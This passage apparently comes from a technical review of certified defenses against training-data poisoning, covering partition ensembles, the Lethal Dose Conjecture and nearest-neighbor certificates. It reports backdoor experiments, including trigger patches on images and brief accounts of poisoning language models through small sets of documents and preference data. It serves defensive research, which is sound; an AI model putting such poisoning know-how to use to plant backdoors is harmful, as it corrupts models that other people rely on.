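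The ensembles use narrower networks and less data per network, and either could lower accuracy. Wang and Feizi also trained single networks of different widths on the whole training set, so the two effects can be separated for k = 4. The original network, with width 128, reached 52.5% top-1 accuracy. A network of width 64, the width used for four partitions, reached 50.7%. When networks of that width were trained on a quarter of the data, accuracy was 24.0%, and combining four of them by vote raised it to 32.1%.

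The narrower network therefore accounts for about 2 of the 20 percentage points lost. Wider base classifiers would probably recover little, since doubling the original width to 256 added only one point even with all the data.

Some of the remaining loss may come from shorter training. Each network makes 20 passes over its own data, so with 16 partitions, each base classifier processes only as many images, counting repeats, as the single model does in 1.25 passes. Wang and Feizi did not test whether small partitions benefit from more passes.

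On ImageNet64×64, voting added between 3 and 8 points to top-1 accuracy. It helped more on CIFAR-10, where an ensemble of 50 was about 14 points more accurate than its average base classifier. Wang and Feizi conclude that base classifiers need decent accuracy of their own, even though in theory many weak classifiers with different errors could form an accurate ensemble. Their ensembles were a hard test of that theory, because errors have little chance to cancel when 16 votes are spread over 1,000 classes.

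### A rule for choosing the number of partitions

If the ensemble is only somewhat more accurate than its members, a defender can choose k by looking at a single base classifier. Suppose a learner needs m training samples to reach the accuracy the defender wants. A training set of N samples split into k partitions gives each base classifier N/k samples, which is enough as long as N/k is at least m. The largest acceptable number of partitions is then about

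k ≈ N / m

Wang and Feizi call this the data-to-complexity ratio. The Lethal Dose Conjecture of Wang and colleagues uses the same kind of ratio to bound how many poisoned samples any defense can tolerate.

The defender does not need to know m in advance. The defender can test whether 16 partitions are acceptable by training one network of width 32 on a sixteenth of the data and measuring its accuracy. This takes 0.2 hours, compared with 2.9 hours for the full ensemble. If the accuracy is too low, the defender can try a larger share of the data. The data may already contain poison, so the measured accuracy is only a guide to choosing k and is not part of the certificate.

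Wang and Feizi's results for single networks trained on 1/3, 1/4, 1/7, 1/9 and 1/16 of the data let us check the rule. For several accuracy targets, the next table compares the largest tested k that the rule allows with the largest tested k at which the ensemble reached the target.

| Target | Largest k by the rule | Largest k that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy of 30% | 3 | 4 |
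| Top-5 accuracy of 50% | 3 | 4 |
| Top-10 accuracy of 50% | 4 | 9 |
| Top-20 accuracy of 60% | 4 | 9 |
| Top-50 accuracy of 80% | 3 | 7 |
| Top-100 accuracy of 90% | 3 | 4 |
| Top-100 accuracy of 80% | 7 | 16 |

The rule's limit on the number of partitions was too low for all seven targets, in several cases by a factor of more than two. The ensemble was more accurate than the single network in all 35 comparisons that Wang and Feizi report, so the limit was never too high. A defender can therefore treat N/m as a safe starting point and try somewhat larger values.

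One measurement looks odd, because the single network lost 8.9 points of top-1 accuracy when its share of the data fell from a third to a quarter, but only 5.5 points when it fell from a quarter to a seventh. Wang and Feizi do not explain the difference. If the figure for a third of the data is too high, the rule is even more conservative than the table indicates.

For a defender who wants to keep the single model's top-1 accuracy, the rule gives k = 1, or no partitioning. The network's accuracy was 52.5% with all the data and 32.9% with a third of it. The rule is also based only on accuracy. The k that gives the largest certified radius depends on how quickly the vote gap shrinks, which Wang and Feizi did not measure.

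### Resistance beyond the certificate

Because a base classifier can often withstand several poisoned samples in practice, an ensemble may resist attacks much larger than its certified radius. Wang and Feizi tested this with a simple backdoor. They pasted a black square onto the center of randomly chosen training images and relabeled those images as class 0. After training, they pasted the same square onto every test image and counted how many the model assigned to class 0. The square was either 16 by 16 pixels, which is a sixteenth of the image, or a single pixel.

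The table shows the share of test images assigned to class 0 by the single model and by ensembles of 4 and 16.

| Poisoned images | Large square: single model | Large square: k = 4 | Large square: k = 16 | One pixel: single model | One pixel: k = 4 | One pixel: k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70.3% | 56.9% | 22.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 85.2% | 78.3% | 56.7% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
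| 128 | 95.0% | 92.2% | 83.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 384 | 98.3% | 96.5% | 97.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 1,281 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 67.4% | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| 3,843 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 80.9% | 66.9% | 2.1% |

All of these attacks are much larger than the certificate covers. Each altered image counts as two changes, so altering even 32 images is an attack of size 64. With 16 partitions, the ensemble still reduced that attack's success rate from 70.3% to 22.5%. Against 3,843 images with a single black pixel, it reduced the success rate from 80.9% to 2.1%.

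Values of a few tenths of a percent mean that the backdoor has no real effect, since class 0 makes up 0.1% of the test images anyway. The ensembles' slightly higher values may come from the tie-breaking rule, which favors class 0.

A base classifier's ability to withstand a few poisoned samples does not explain why the ensemble resists poisoning better than a single model. The hash spreads the poisoned images about evenly, so if 0.3% of the training set is poisoned, about 0.3% of each partition is too. If only the percentage mattered, every base classifier and the ensemble would be as vulnerable as the single model.

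Wang and Feizi's explanation is poisoning overfitting, their term for an attack succeeding less often when the training set shrinks and the percentage of poisoned samples stays the same. For the backdoor to work on new images, the network has to learn the rule that a black square means class 0. If it sees only a few poisoned images, it may just learn to assign those particular images to class 0.

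In the one-pixel tests, the attack's success depended heavily on how many poisoned images each model trained on. With a single model trained on 1,281 poisoned images, the attack succeeded on 67% of images. When Wang and Feizi poisoned 3,843 images and split the data into three partitions, each base classifier again trained on about 1,281, and the attack succeeded on 75%. In two other tests, each base classifier trained on about 427 poisoned images. The success rate was 15.5% with 0.1% of the data poisoned and almost the same, 16.9%, with 0.3% poisoned.

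For the large square, the amount of clean data also mattered. When each base classifier had about eight poisoned images, the attack succeeded on 57% of test images with four partitions and 84% with 16. A base classifier with less clean data apparently learns an obvious trigger from fewer examples.

Souly and colleagues found that 250 malicious documents planted a backdoor that made language models of every size they tested produce gibberish, but 100 documents did not. If the same threshold held for base classifiers, 250 documents spread evenly over three partitions would fail, because each partition would receive only about 83. They did not test ensembles, however.

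The resistance ends when most base classifiers receive enough poison to learn the trigger. For the large square, 384 images were enough, just 0.03% of the training set. Each of the 16 base classifiers received about 24 of them, and the attack succeeded almost as often as against the single model. An attacker who could steer images into particular partitions would need fewer, because controlling nine of the 16 votes is enough. The resistance also has limited value because the 16-partition ensemble misclassifies more than four fifths of clean images, so an image on which the backdoor fails may well get some other wrong label.

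Ghitu and Wicker also tested an attack far larger than their certificate covers. They poisoned 10% of the preference data to make language models mention a target such as Tesla or Starbucks, and compared a single model with an ensemble of 20. The ensemble reduced the attack's success rate in all 24 comparisons, in one case from 48.9% to 5.7%. Poisoning overfitting may not be the only reason, because the attack succeeded less than half the time against each of the single models, and a majority vote tends to suppress words that only a minority of the ensemble would choose.

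Other attacks may not weaken when the defender splits the data. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) studies attacks that insert samples to lower a linear classifier's overall accuracy. Their effect depends largely on how the clean data are distributed. Each partition has about the same distribution as the whole training set, so the paper predicts similar damage in each. Wang and Feizi suggest that attackers could design backdoors that avoid poisoning overfitting. A defender can rely only on the certificate against such attacks. Mohgaonkar and colleagues extend the certificate for label flipping by proving that some base classifiers vote the same way after a label is flipped.

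## The Lethal Dose Conjecture and the limit set by a learner's need for data

The experiments so far measured how much accuracy one kind of defense loses when its classifiers have little data. Wang and colleagues conjecture that no defense, with or without partitions, can avoid this loss completely, because the amount of clean data a task requires limits how much poison any defense can tolerate. Their Lethal Dose Conjecture states that if even the best learner needs n clean samples for an accurate prediction, then no defense that trains on N samples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones. With 50,000 training samples and a task that requires 1,000, the limit would be around 50.

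The intuition is that if more than one sample in n is poisoned, a random draw of n samples will usually contain poison. A learner that needs n samples then has no clean set to learn from.

### The formal statement

The conjecture concerns a single input x₀ whose most likely label is y₀. Let c be the number of classes, and let n be the smallest number of random clean samples with which some learner predicts y₀ with probability at least τ, a fixed value such as 90%. The conjecture is that, for every learner and every training set size N, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data can reduce the probability of predicting y₀ to 1/c or less by inserting or deleting, on average, at most on the order of N/n samples.

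Wang and colleagues write the limit as Θ(N/n), which means that it lies between two multiples of N/n that do not depend on N or n. The conjecture does not give the values of these multiples. If they were 0.1 and 10, N/n = 50 would put the limit between 5 and 500.

The conjecture is pointwise: each input has its own n and its own limit. A handwritten 1 is usually easier to learn than an 8, so it should also take more poison to change. The limits for individual inputs form a distribution over a test set, whereas an average over the test set would not reveal the limit for any one input. However, *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* points out that these pointwise limits may overestimate the power of attacks on overall accuracy, because the attacker must use the same poisoned training set against every test input.

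The conjecture covers only "plausible" learners, a set that Wang and colleagues define separately for each task. Without this restriction it would be false, because a learner that ignores its data and always answers "cat" is right about every cat, however much the training set is poisoned. A plausible learner must learn from the training set how inputs relate to labels. In the simplest definition, swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" throughout the training set also swaps the learner's probabilities of giving those two answers.

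### Two tasks in which the conjecture holds

Wang and colleagues call their easiest task bijection uncovering. Each of c possible inputs has a different one of c labels, and the learner has to find out which label goes with which input. Every training sample is one of the c correct pairs, drawn at random. Image classification would be like this with perfect features, because the learner could already sort the images into c groups and would only have to find each group's label.

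Suppose that y₀ and some other label y₁ are both missing from the training set. Swapping them changes nothing in the data, so a plausible learner must give both answers the same probability, which is at most 1/2. A set of n random samples misses both labels with probability (1 − 2/c)ⁿ, and the learner is wrong at least half of the time when this happens. A learner that is right with probability τ therefore needs enough samples that

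(1 − 2/c)ⁿ ≤ 2(1 − τ)

With 100 classes and τ = 90%, n must be at least 80, and it grows in proportion to the number of classes. Wang and colleagues prove only this lower bound, but the conjecture also needs an upper bound, because a larger n would mean a smaller limit N/n. A learner that memorizes every pair it sees provides the upper bound. The probability that 230 samples miss a given pair is just under 10%, so n lies between 80 and 230.

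If a plausible learner with N training samples predicts y₀ with probability at most 1/c, the attacker doesn't need to change the training set. Otherwise, some other label y₁ has probability at most 1/c, because the probabilities add up to 1. The attacker then swaps y₀ and y₁ throughout the training set. This swaps the learner's probabilities for the two labels, so it now predicts y₀ with probability at most 1/c.

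On average, 2N/c samples carry one of the two labels. With N = 50,000 and 100 classes, the attacker relabels about 1,000 samples, which counts as an attack of size 2,000. For this task N/n is between 217 and 625, so the attack size is about three to nine times N/n. This ratio stays in a similar range for other values of N and c, as the conjecture requires.

Instance memorization is the opposite extreme. Each of the m possible inputs has an independent label, so the learner can only memorize labels and can't infer one from another. If x₀ is missing from the training set, the learner has to guess its label, whereas in bijection uncovering it could work out a deleted label by elimination. The attacker can force a guess by deleting every copy of x₀, an average of N/m samples. With 1,000 inputs and ten classes, the best learner needs n = 2,197 samples to be right 90% of the time. If N is 50,000,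 the attacker deletes about 50 samples, roughly twice N/n.

### Gaussian classes and total variation distance

A more general argument uses the total variation distance δ between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Wang and colleagues prove that n samples improve a learner's chance of telling the two distributions apart by at most n·δ, so a learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ samples. They also prove that an attacker can make N samples from one distribution look exactly like samples from the other by altering δN of them on average. If the two distributions have different correct answers for x₀, the attacker can therefore make any learner fail on one of them.

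They apply this to a task in which every class is a Gaussian cloud of points, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, around a center that the learner does not know. The best prediction for x₀ is the class with the nearest center. Let s be how much farther x₀ is from the second-nearest center than from the nearest. The attacker shifts the second-nearest cloud toward x₀ by slightly more than s. Its center is then the nearest, and the training set looks like clean data from another task of the same kind, in which that cloud's class is the best prediction for x₀.

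The attacker must alter a fraction Δ of that class's samples, where Δ is the total variation distance between two such clouds whose centers are s apart. Δ equals the probability that a standard normal variable lies between −s/2 and s/2. For s = 1, Δ is about 0.38. With c = 10 classes and 50,000 samples, the attacker alters about 1,900 of the 5,000 samples in the class. A learner needs at least on the order of c/Δ clean samples, which is about 26 here, and dividing 50,000 by 26 also gives about 1,900.

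The agreement is less complete than in the other two tasks, because Wang and colleagues do not show that any learner succeeds with so few samples, and none can when s is small. For s = 0.1, the bound is about 25 samples per class, but distinguishing two clouds that are 0.1 apart with 90% reliability takes about 660, because averaging reduces noise only with the square root of the number of samples. The true N/n is then much smaller than the number of samples altered in the attack. The proof therefore leaves the conjecture open for inputs almost equally close to two classes.

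### Why DPA would be optimal up to a constant

If each partition holds n samples, DPA's certified radius is about N · g(n) / (2n), where g(n) is the vote gap. Suppose that n is the number of samples the best learner needs and that the gap is then at least some fixed value. The radius is of order N/n, which is the most that the conjecture allows any defense. Wang and colleagues conclude that DPA is optimal up to a constant factor when it uses the most data-efficient learner. The argument has four premises:

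- the conjecture is true for the task;
- the defender has the most data-efficient learner;
- that learner's vote gap stays above a fixed value;
- the hash function spreads the samples evenly, so that each partition resembles a random sample.

The defender rarely has the best learner. With perfect features, CIFAR-10 would be a case of bijection uncovering with ten classes, and a learner would need between 8 and 22 images for 90% accuracy. N/n would then be between about 2,300 and 6,300, whereas Levine and Feizi's best median certified robustness was 9. Their base classifiers were only 56% accurate, even with 1,000 training images each. If the conjecture holds, most of this difference comes from the base learner, and a new voting method could recover little of it. The best learner may also differ between inputs, while DPA uses the same learner and the same k for every input. In their summary,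 Wang and Feizi describe DPA as near-optimal "when paired with the most data-efficient learners".

The premise about the vote gap holds if τ is well above one half. A base classifier that is right 90% of the time chooses any one wrong class at most 10% of the time, so the gap is at least 0.8 and the radius is about 0.4 · N/n. If τ were 40%, a single wrong class could receive the other 60% of the votes, and DPA would then certify the wrong answer no matter how large the training set was.

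An even spread is a reasonable assumption for photographs, which rarely repeat exactly, but it fails in the tasks for which Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture. Those tasks have few distinct samples, and a hash of a sample's content sends all identical copies to the same partition, so only one base classifier would ever see x₀. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, had to extend Levine and Feizi's hashing method to handle repeated examples. If the attacker can replace samples but not reorder them, cutting the training set into consecutive blocks is simpler. Even with a good hash, chance affects the vote shares of a small ensemble. With 50 independent votes, a share of 70% has a standard deviation of more than 6 percentage points.

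The constant factor can matter a lot in practice. In bijection uncovering with 100 classes and 50,000 samples, a defender who has solved the problem of repeated samples can train 217 base classifiers on partitions of 230 samples each, so DPA can certify at most 108 changes. The label-swapping attack makes 2,000 changes. The true limit could be anywhere between these two numbers, a range of almost 20 to 1, and DPA would count as optimal at either end. Averaging 16 networks per partition, as Rezaei and colleagues did, noticeably improves certified accuracy but changes only the constant, so the conjecture cannot help a defender choose between methods that differ in this way.

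### What learning theory has proved about targeted poisoning

Other researchers have studied the same question with learning theory, which bounds a learner's error over a whole class of tasks. In their model, the attacker knows the test input and replaces a share η of the training samples. Gao and colleagues showed that if the number of replaced samples grows more slowly than the training set, any learnable class of tasks remains learnable, with certificates. For some classes, an attacker who replaces a fixed share of the data can make nearly every prediction wrong. Wang and colleagues present their conjecture as a more precise version of this result, because it places the threshold at a share of about 1/n.

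*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proved such a threshold for tasks without label noise. The lowest error that a learner can guarantee under attack is of order d · η. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of classifiers is by the largest number of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible way.

Their learner works much like DPA, and its partitions are about 7ηN blocks of consecutive samples. The attacker can reach at most about a sixth of the blocks. If fewer than a sixth of the base classifiers would be wrong without poison, fewer than a third are wrong with it, and the majority is still right. The share of test inputs on which a sixth or more are wrong without poison is at most six times the average error of one base classifier. A known algorithm has an average error of at most about d/n when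 trained on n samples, which is 7ηd for blocks of this size, so the ensemble's error is at most 42ηd.

For the lower bound, Hanneke and colleagues construct a distribution in which almost all of the d inputs are rare. In at least half the cases, a rare test input appears at most ηN times in the training set, so the attacker can relabel every copy. No learner can then have an error below ηd/32, as long as this is under 1%. The construction closely resembles instance memorization.

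These bounds support the conjecture's scaling. Without poison, a learner needs about d/ε samples to reach an error of ε. With poison, it can keep the error near ε if the poisoned share is at most of order ε/d, which is again about one sample in n. Partitioning with a suitable base learner is also provably optimal in this setting, up to a constant. But the constants 42 and 1/32 are far apart. If an attacker replaces 100 of a million samples and d is 10, the bounds place the lowest achievable error between 0.003% and 4.2%. The bounds also concern an average over test inputs and a distribution chosen to be difficult, so they do not prove the conjecture's claim about each input of each task.

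All of these certificates guarantee only that a prediction is stable. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) gave the first guarantees that a prediction is also correct despite a targeted attack. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (2024) derives a limit on such guarantees for each input, assuming that the true labeling rule is not too complex. A learner can guarantee the label of x against b poisoned samples only if all sufficiently simple rules that make at most b mistakes on the training set agree on the label of x. Like the conjecture, this limit applies to each input separately, but it depends on the particular training set and does not involve n.

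### Noisy labels and the role of randomness

Labels are noisy when the same input can have different labels. The simplest example is a biased coin, where the learner sees N tosses and predicts the next one. Before training, an attacker who knows how the next toss will land may change a share η of the N tosses. Hanneke and colleagues showed that deterministic learners do badly at this task. A deterministic learner must switch from predicting tails to predicting heads at some number of heads. If the coin's bias puts the expected number of heads at that point, the attacker can change on the order of √N tosses to push the count to whichever side makes the prediction wrong. The error can approach 100%, although a learner trained on clean data would be wrong only about half the time.

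*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proved that a learner can solve this problem by making random choices. The learner's excess error is its error minus that of the best classifier in the class. The lowest excess error it can guarantee is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors.

For the coin, d is 1, and the learner can take a random sample of about 1/η tosses and predict the majority. The attacker controls about one toss in the sample, but usually has to change on the order of √(1/η) tosses to reverse the majority. No learner can do better than √η. Suppose the probability of heads rises from 1/2 − √η to 1/2 + √η. A good learner has to go from almost always predicting tails to almost always predicting heads. This range contains about 1/√η steps of width η, so in at least one step the learner's probability of predicting heads must change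 by about √η. If the coin's bias lies in that step, the attacker can exploit the change.

For a general class of classifiers, the learner picks one at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with the classifier's error rate on the training set. Changing a share η of the samples changes each error rate by at most η, so the probabilities shift only a little. Researchers use the same method in differential privacy to limit how much one person's data can affect a result.

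Chornomaz and colleagues also found that any guarantee achievable against an attacker who cannot see the learner's random numbers is also achievable against one who can. The learner draws one number r between 0 and 1 and predicts heads if r is at most the probability of heads that the original learner would have used. An attacker who shifts this probability from 60% to 58% changes the prediction only if r falls between the two values. Knowing r does not help the attacker, because the distribution of the data was fixed before the learner drew r. DPA's fixed random seeds are therefore not a weakness in themselves, provided the defender chooses them at random and the method is designed this way.

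Collecting more data does not reduce the excess error if the attacker's share of the data stays the same. For every learner there is a single distribution on which the attacker can force an excess error of order √(dη) at infinitely many sample sizes. The proved upper bound, 36 · √(dη) · ln(e/(dη)), is too loose for most practical purposes. It is below 100% only when dη is less than about 0.000004, which for d = 10 means fewer than about one poisoned sample in 2.5 million.

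The scaling still fits the conjecture. Reducing the excess error to ε takes on the order of d/ε² clean samples, and the tolerable share of poisoned samples is on the order of ε²/d, again about one in n. But adding a small excess error is a much weaker attack than the one in the conjecture, which makes the prediction no better than a guess.

### A counterexample to the general wording

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a general proof or refutation of the conjecture. But the coin problem shows that it cannot hold with the same constant for all tasks. Suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time, so "heads" is the label y₀. A learner that predicts the majority needs about 4,100 tosses to predict "heads" with 90% probability, and no plausible learner needs fewer. With a million training tosses, N/n is about 240.

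In a million tosses, heads lead by about 20,000, so the attacker has to delete about 20,000 heads to reverse the majority. Under the conjecture, the attacker only has to reduce the probability of "heads" to one half, and can do so by attacking half of all training sets. The average attack size over all training sets is then still almost 10,000, or about 40 times N/n. For a coin that lands heads 50.1% of the time, the factor is about 400 if there are enough tosses. The factor grows without limit as the coin becomes fairer, because n grows with the inverse square of the bias while the majority's lead shrinks only in proportion to the bias.

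The formal statement includes tasks with noisy labels, so it needs either a restriction on the noise or a constant that depends on the noise. The counterexample does not affect tasks without noise, where the proved cases and the bounds of Hanneke and colleagues agree with the conjecture.

The coin also shows that a defender can sometimes certify more changes by giving each base classifier too little data to be accurate. Blocks of 4,100 tosses produce about 240 votes, which can certify at most 121 changes. If every toss is its own block, each base classifier is right only 51% of the time and the vote gap is just 2%, but the ensemble has a million votes and certifies about 10,000 changes. The gap here grows only with the square root of the block size, so g(n)/n is largest for the smallest blocks. Image classifiers trained from scratch behave differently, because they learn almost nothing from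 a single image.

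## Augmentation and fixed image features as ways to learn from small partitions

If a new base learner needs only half as much data as the old one to reach the same accuracy, the defender can use twice as many partitions without losing accuracy. More generally, if the new learner does as well with n/a samples as the old one did with n, the defender can split the training set into a·k partitions instead of k. If the vote gap g stays the same, the certified radius grows from about k·g/2 to about a·k·g/2, and the ceiling on the radius also rises by a factor of a.

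With 50 partitions of CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's ensemble had a median certified robustness of 9. If a learner could match their base classifiers with 500 images instead of 1,000, the ensemble could use 100 partitions, which would raise the median to about 18 and keep clean accuracy around 70%.

This calculation assumes that equal base-classifier accuracy means equal vote gaps, but the gaps also depend on how similar the base classifiers' errors are. Researchers therefore have to measure certified accuracy as well as base-classifier accuracy.

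The factor a follows from the DPA formula alone and would hold even if the Lethal Dose Conjecture were false. If the conjecture is true, no defense can do much better than DPA with the best learner, so data efficiency is the main thing left to improve.

### Stronger augmentation

Wang and colleagues tested this idea with data augmentation, which means training a network on randomly altered copies of its images. Levine and Feizi had altered images only mildly, with random crops and, on CIFAR-10, mirroring. Wang and colleagues used AutoAugment, a 2019 method that searches for the alterations that most improve accuracy on a given dataset. The search produces a policy of 25 pairs of operations, and each operation has its own probability and strength. The program picks one pair at random each time the network trains on an image. One pair in the CIFAR-10 policy rotates the image slightly with a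 probability of 70%, then shifts it sideways with a probability of 30%. Other operations slant the image, change its contrast or colors, or invert it.

Augmentation teaches a network that a slightly rotated or recolored truck is still a truck, which the network would otherwise have to learn from additional photographs. Each base classifier still uses only its own partition's images, so the DPA certificate applies as long as the defender fixes the random seeds.

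On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues tried two published policies, one found for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet. On GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, they used a policy found for photographs of house numbers. They kept the Network-in-Network base classifiers from the original experiments but used a different training schedule. The last row of the table is calculated from the other settings.

| Setting | Baseline | AutoAugment on CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment on GTSRB |
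|---|---|---|---|
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Images per batch | 128 | 16 | 16 |
| Passes over the data | 200 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Updates to a network with 200 training images | 400 | 7,800 | 13,000 |

Wang and colleagues first measured the accuracy of single base classifiers trained on 1/k of the data, with k between 50 and 500, or 100 to 1,000 images on CIFAR-10. With either policy, the new learner matched the baseline's accuracy using about half as much data. On GTSRB, it needed a quarter to a third as much.

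They then built full ensembles. Their baselines used 50, 100 and 250 partitions on CIFAR-10 and 50 and 100 on GTSRB. For each baseline, they raised the number of partitions for the new learner until its base-classifier accuracy fell to the baseline's level. At similar certified accuracy, the attack size that the ensembles tolerated roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB. These factors agree with the reductions in the data needed, so the vote gaps must have stayed about the same.

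The baseline with 50 partitions certified 46.4% of CIFAR-10 test images at attack size 10. If the new learner doubles the tolerated attack size, it certifies about 46% at size 20, which is about 12 percentage points more than the 34.0% certified there by the better baseline, with 250 partitions. By comparison, Wang and colleagues' Finite Aggregation, which changes how the defender combines the data but not the learner, raised certified accuracy by a few points at most.

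The extra robustness requires more computation. On CIFAR-10, the new schedule processes each image three times as often, and on GTSRB five times as often. Prediction also needs about twice as many networks on CIFAR-10 and three to four times as many on GTSRB.

### What the augmentation test leaves open

Wang and colleagues changed the augmentation and the training schedule together, so their experiment does not separate the two effects. The schedule may matter a lot for small partitions. With 250 partitions, a baseline network has about 200 images, which fill fewer than two batches, so it receives only about 400 updates. A network in the matching augmented ensemble has about 100 images and receives about 4,200 updates. Its lower learning rate makes each update smaller, so the number of updates alone does not show how much better trained it is. A run with the old augmentation and the new schedule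 would have separated the two effects.

Knowing which change helped matters to a defender who wants to improve the learner further, or to find out whether Levine and Feizi's augmentation could achieve better results than they originally reported. It makes no difference to the certificate, since both changes are part of the base learner.

The larger gain on GTSRB may be related to lighting. Several pairs in the house-number policy include histogram equalization, which had already helped Levine and Feizi on GTSRB. The policy also includes slants and rotations, which make a sign look roughly as it would from a different angle.

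The search that produced the CIFAR-10 policy used labeled CIFAR-10 images, so in principle someone who had poisoned those images before the search could have influenced the policy, and through it every base classifier at once. The certificate is sound if the policy counts as fixed before the attack, which is reasonable for a published policy. A defender with a new dataset should not run such a search on training data that may contain poison, but can borrow a policy found on other data. The ImageNet policy gave about the same improvement without using any CIFAR-10 images. *TrivialAugment* (Muller, 2021) needs no search. It picks one operation and one strength at random for each image, and performs as well as methods that search for a policy.

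Even a doubled median radius of 18 images is only 0.04% of CIFAR-10's training set. To raise the median to 500 images, or 1% of the training set, a learner would have to match the baseline's accuracy when trained on about 18 images, fewer than two per class. Augmentation is unlikely to achieve that for a network trained from scratch.

### Nearest neighbors as a defense

One way to supply such knowledge is to describe each image by features that someone designed in advance. Jia, Cao and Gong, who introduced the bagging defense, took this approach in a second paper, *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020). They observed that k-nearest neighbors, one of the oldest learning methods, already works by majority vote. To classify a new image, it finds the k most similar training images and returns their most common label. The radius-neighbors method instead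 counts every training image within a chosen distance.

In both methods, each voter is a single training image. Altering one image can at worst remove a vote for the winning class and add one for a rival, so the lead shrinks by at most 2. If 1,000 neighbors vote "truck" and 700 vote "car", the prediction is safe against 149 altered images, or 150 if "truck" wins ties. The formula is the same as DPA's, but there are no networks to train and the number of voters can be very large. Jia and colleagues used the 5,000 nearest neighbors by default, which is a tenth of CIFAR-10's training set and equal to the number of images in one class.

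Jia and colleagues measured similarity with histograms of oriented gradients, or HOG features, which were developed in 2005 to detect pedestrians. To compute them, a program measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel and in which direction. It then divides the image into small cells and records how strong the edges are in each direction within each cell, such as a strong horizontal edge at the bottom left. Finally, it rescales these numbers to reduce the effect of local contrast. Images with similar outlines in similar places have similar HOG features, even when their colors and lighting differ.

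A network trained from scratch on 100 images has to learn from them that edges matter more than the exact brightness of each pixel. HOG features build this in without using any training data. The HOG formula is fixed in advance and applied to each image separately, so a poisoned image can't change the features of any other image. An attacker can still insert a mislabeled image that closely resembles the target, and the certificate counts this as one corrupted voter.

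### Why nearest neighbors seemed to beat DPA

To compare the defenses fairly, Jia and colleagues tuned them to about the same accuracy without poisoning, which for DPA meant using 2,500 partitions on MNIST and 500 on CIFAR-10. Levine and Feizi's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 55.7% with 250 partitions and 44.5% with 1,000, so the common level there was probably around 50%. With clean accuracy matched, nearest neighbors tolerated many more poisoned images than DPA or bagging. With 1,000 poisoned images on MNIST, the certified accuracy of radius neighbors was 40.8 percentage points higher than DPA's and 33.5 points higher than bagging's.

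Part of the difference comes from counting an altered image as one change, although it can corrupt two of DPA's partitions. With 2,500 partitions, even a unanimous vote is safe against at most 1,250 corrupted partitions, or 625 altered images. DPA's certified accuracy at 1,000 altered images therefore had to be zero, while radius neighbors certified about 41% of the test set. On CIFAR-10, DPA with 500 partitions cannot certify anything beyond 125 altered images. If the attacker could only insert images, these limits would be twice as high.

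Another part comes from joint certification, which bounds how many test predictions a single attack can overturn together. Suppose radius neighbors correctly classifies one image as a cat and another as a truck, each with a lead of five votes, and that the rival class wins ties. An attacker who alters three training images can overturn either prediction alone. The altered images add at most three votes for the rival, so the attacker must also remove at least two votes for the correct class. To overturn both predictions, the attacker would have to alter two cat images and two truck images, which is one more than the three allowed. At least one prediction must therefore survive, so certified accuracy on this pair is 50%, whereas checking each image separately would give 0%.

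On MNIST with 1,000 poisoned images, joint certification increased the share of the test set that radius neighbors certified by 15.1 percentage points, from about 26% to 41%. The argument does not work for a fixed number of neighbors, because an inserted image can push an existing neighbor out of the vote, and both the cat and the truck could then lose a vote from one insertion.

Joint certification also works for methods other than nearest neighbors, as Chen and colleagues' collective bound for bagging indicated. In a student project at Imperial College London, Ooi computed joint certificates for partition ensembles and certified up to 14% more test samples than DPA does when treating each sample separately. This part of the advantage therefore does not depend on how efficiently a method learns.

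### The same features inside DPA

Wang and colleagues explain the remaining difference another way. If DPA is close to optimal with the right learner, a defense that clearly beats it must use a more data-efficient learner than DPA's. They extracted that learner from the nearest-neighbor defense and used it in DPA.

Wang and colleagues use radius neighbors on HOG features as the base learner. Each base classifier takes the images in its own partition within a set distance of the test image and votes for their most common label. If there are none, it abstains, and the ensemble ignores it. With this learner, DPA reached about the same certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 as Jia and colleagues' nearest-neighbor defenses. Wang and colleagues conclude that nearest neighbors is no stronger a defense than DPA and that its only advantage is starting with a better learner for the accuracy required.

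Abstaining matters because a small partition often contains nothing similar to the test image. A classifier forced to vote would have to guess, and if many classifiers guessed the same way, their votes could outnumber the informed ones. The usual certificate still holds with abstentions because its proof already allows for a poisoned image shrinking the lead by 2, which happens when a correct vote becomes a vote for the rival. Turning an abstention into a vote for the rival shrinks the lead by only 1.

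In the extreme case, each partition holds a single image, and its base classifier votes for that image's label if the image is close enough to the test image and abstains otherwise. Adding up these votes gives exactly the radius-neighbors prediction for the whole training set, so on CIFAR-10 the method is a form of DPA with 50,000 partitions. Radius neighbors can work with partitions this small, unlike a neural network trained from scratch, because its measure of similarity comes from the fixed HOG formula and only the label has to be learned from each image.

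HOG features help only a defender who can accept low accuracy. Outlines alone often fail to distinguish a cat from a dog, and more training images do little to help. Jia and colleagues found a trade-off when they varied the number of neighbors or the distance. Counting fewer neighbors raised accuracy on clean data but made certified accuracy fall faster as the attack grew. At the default of 5,000 neighbors, replacing HOG features with ones from a pretrained network raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 40.6 percentage points at 500 poisoned images. Jia and colleagues left pretrained features out of their main comparison because an attacker might have poisoned the pretrained network.

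### Several networks per partition

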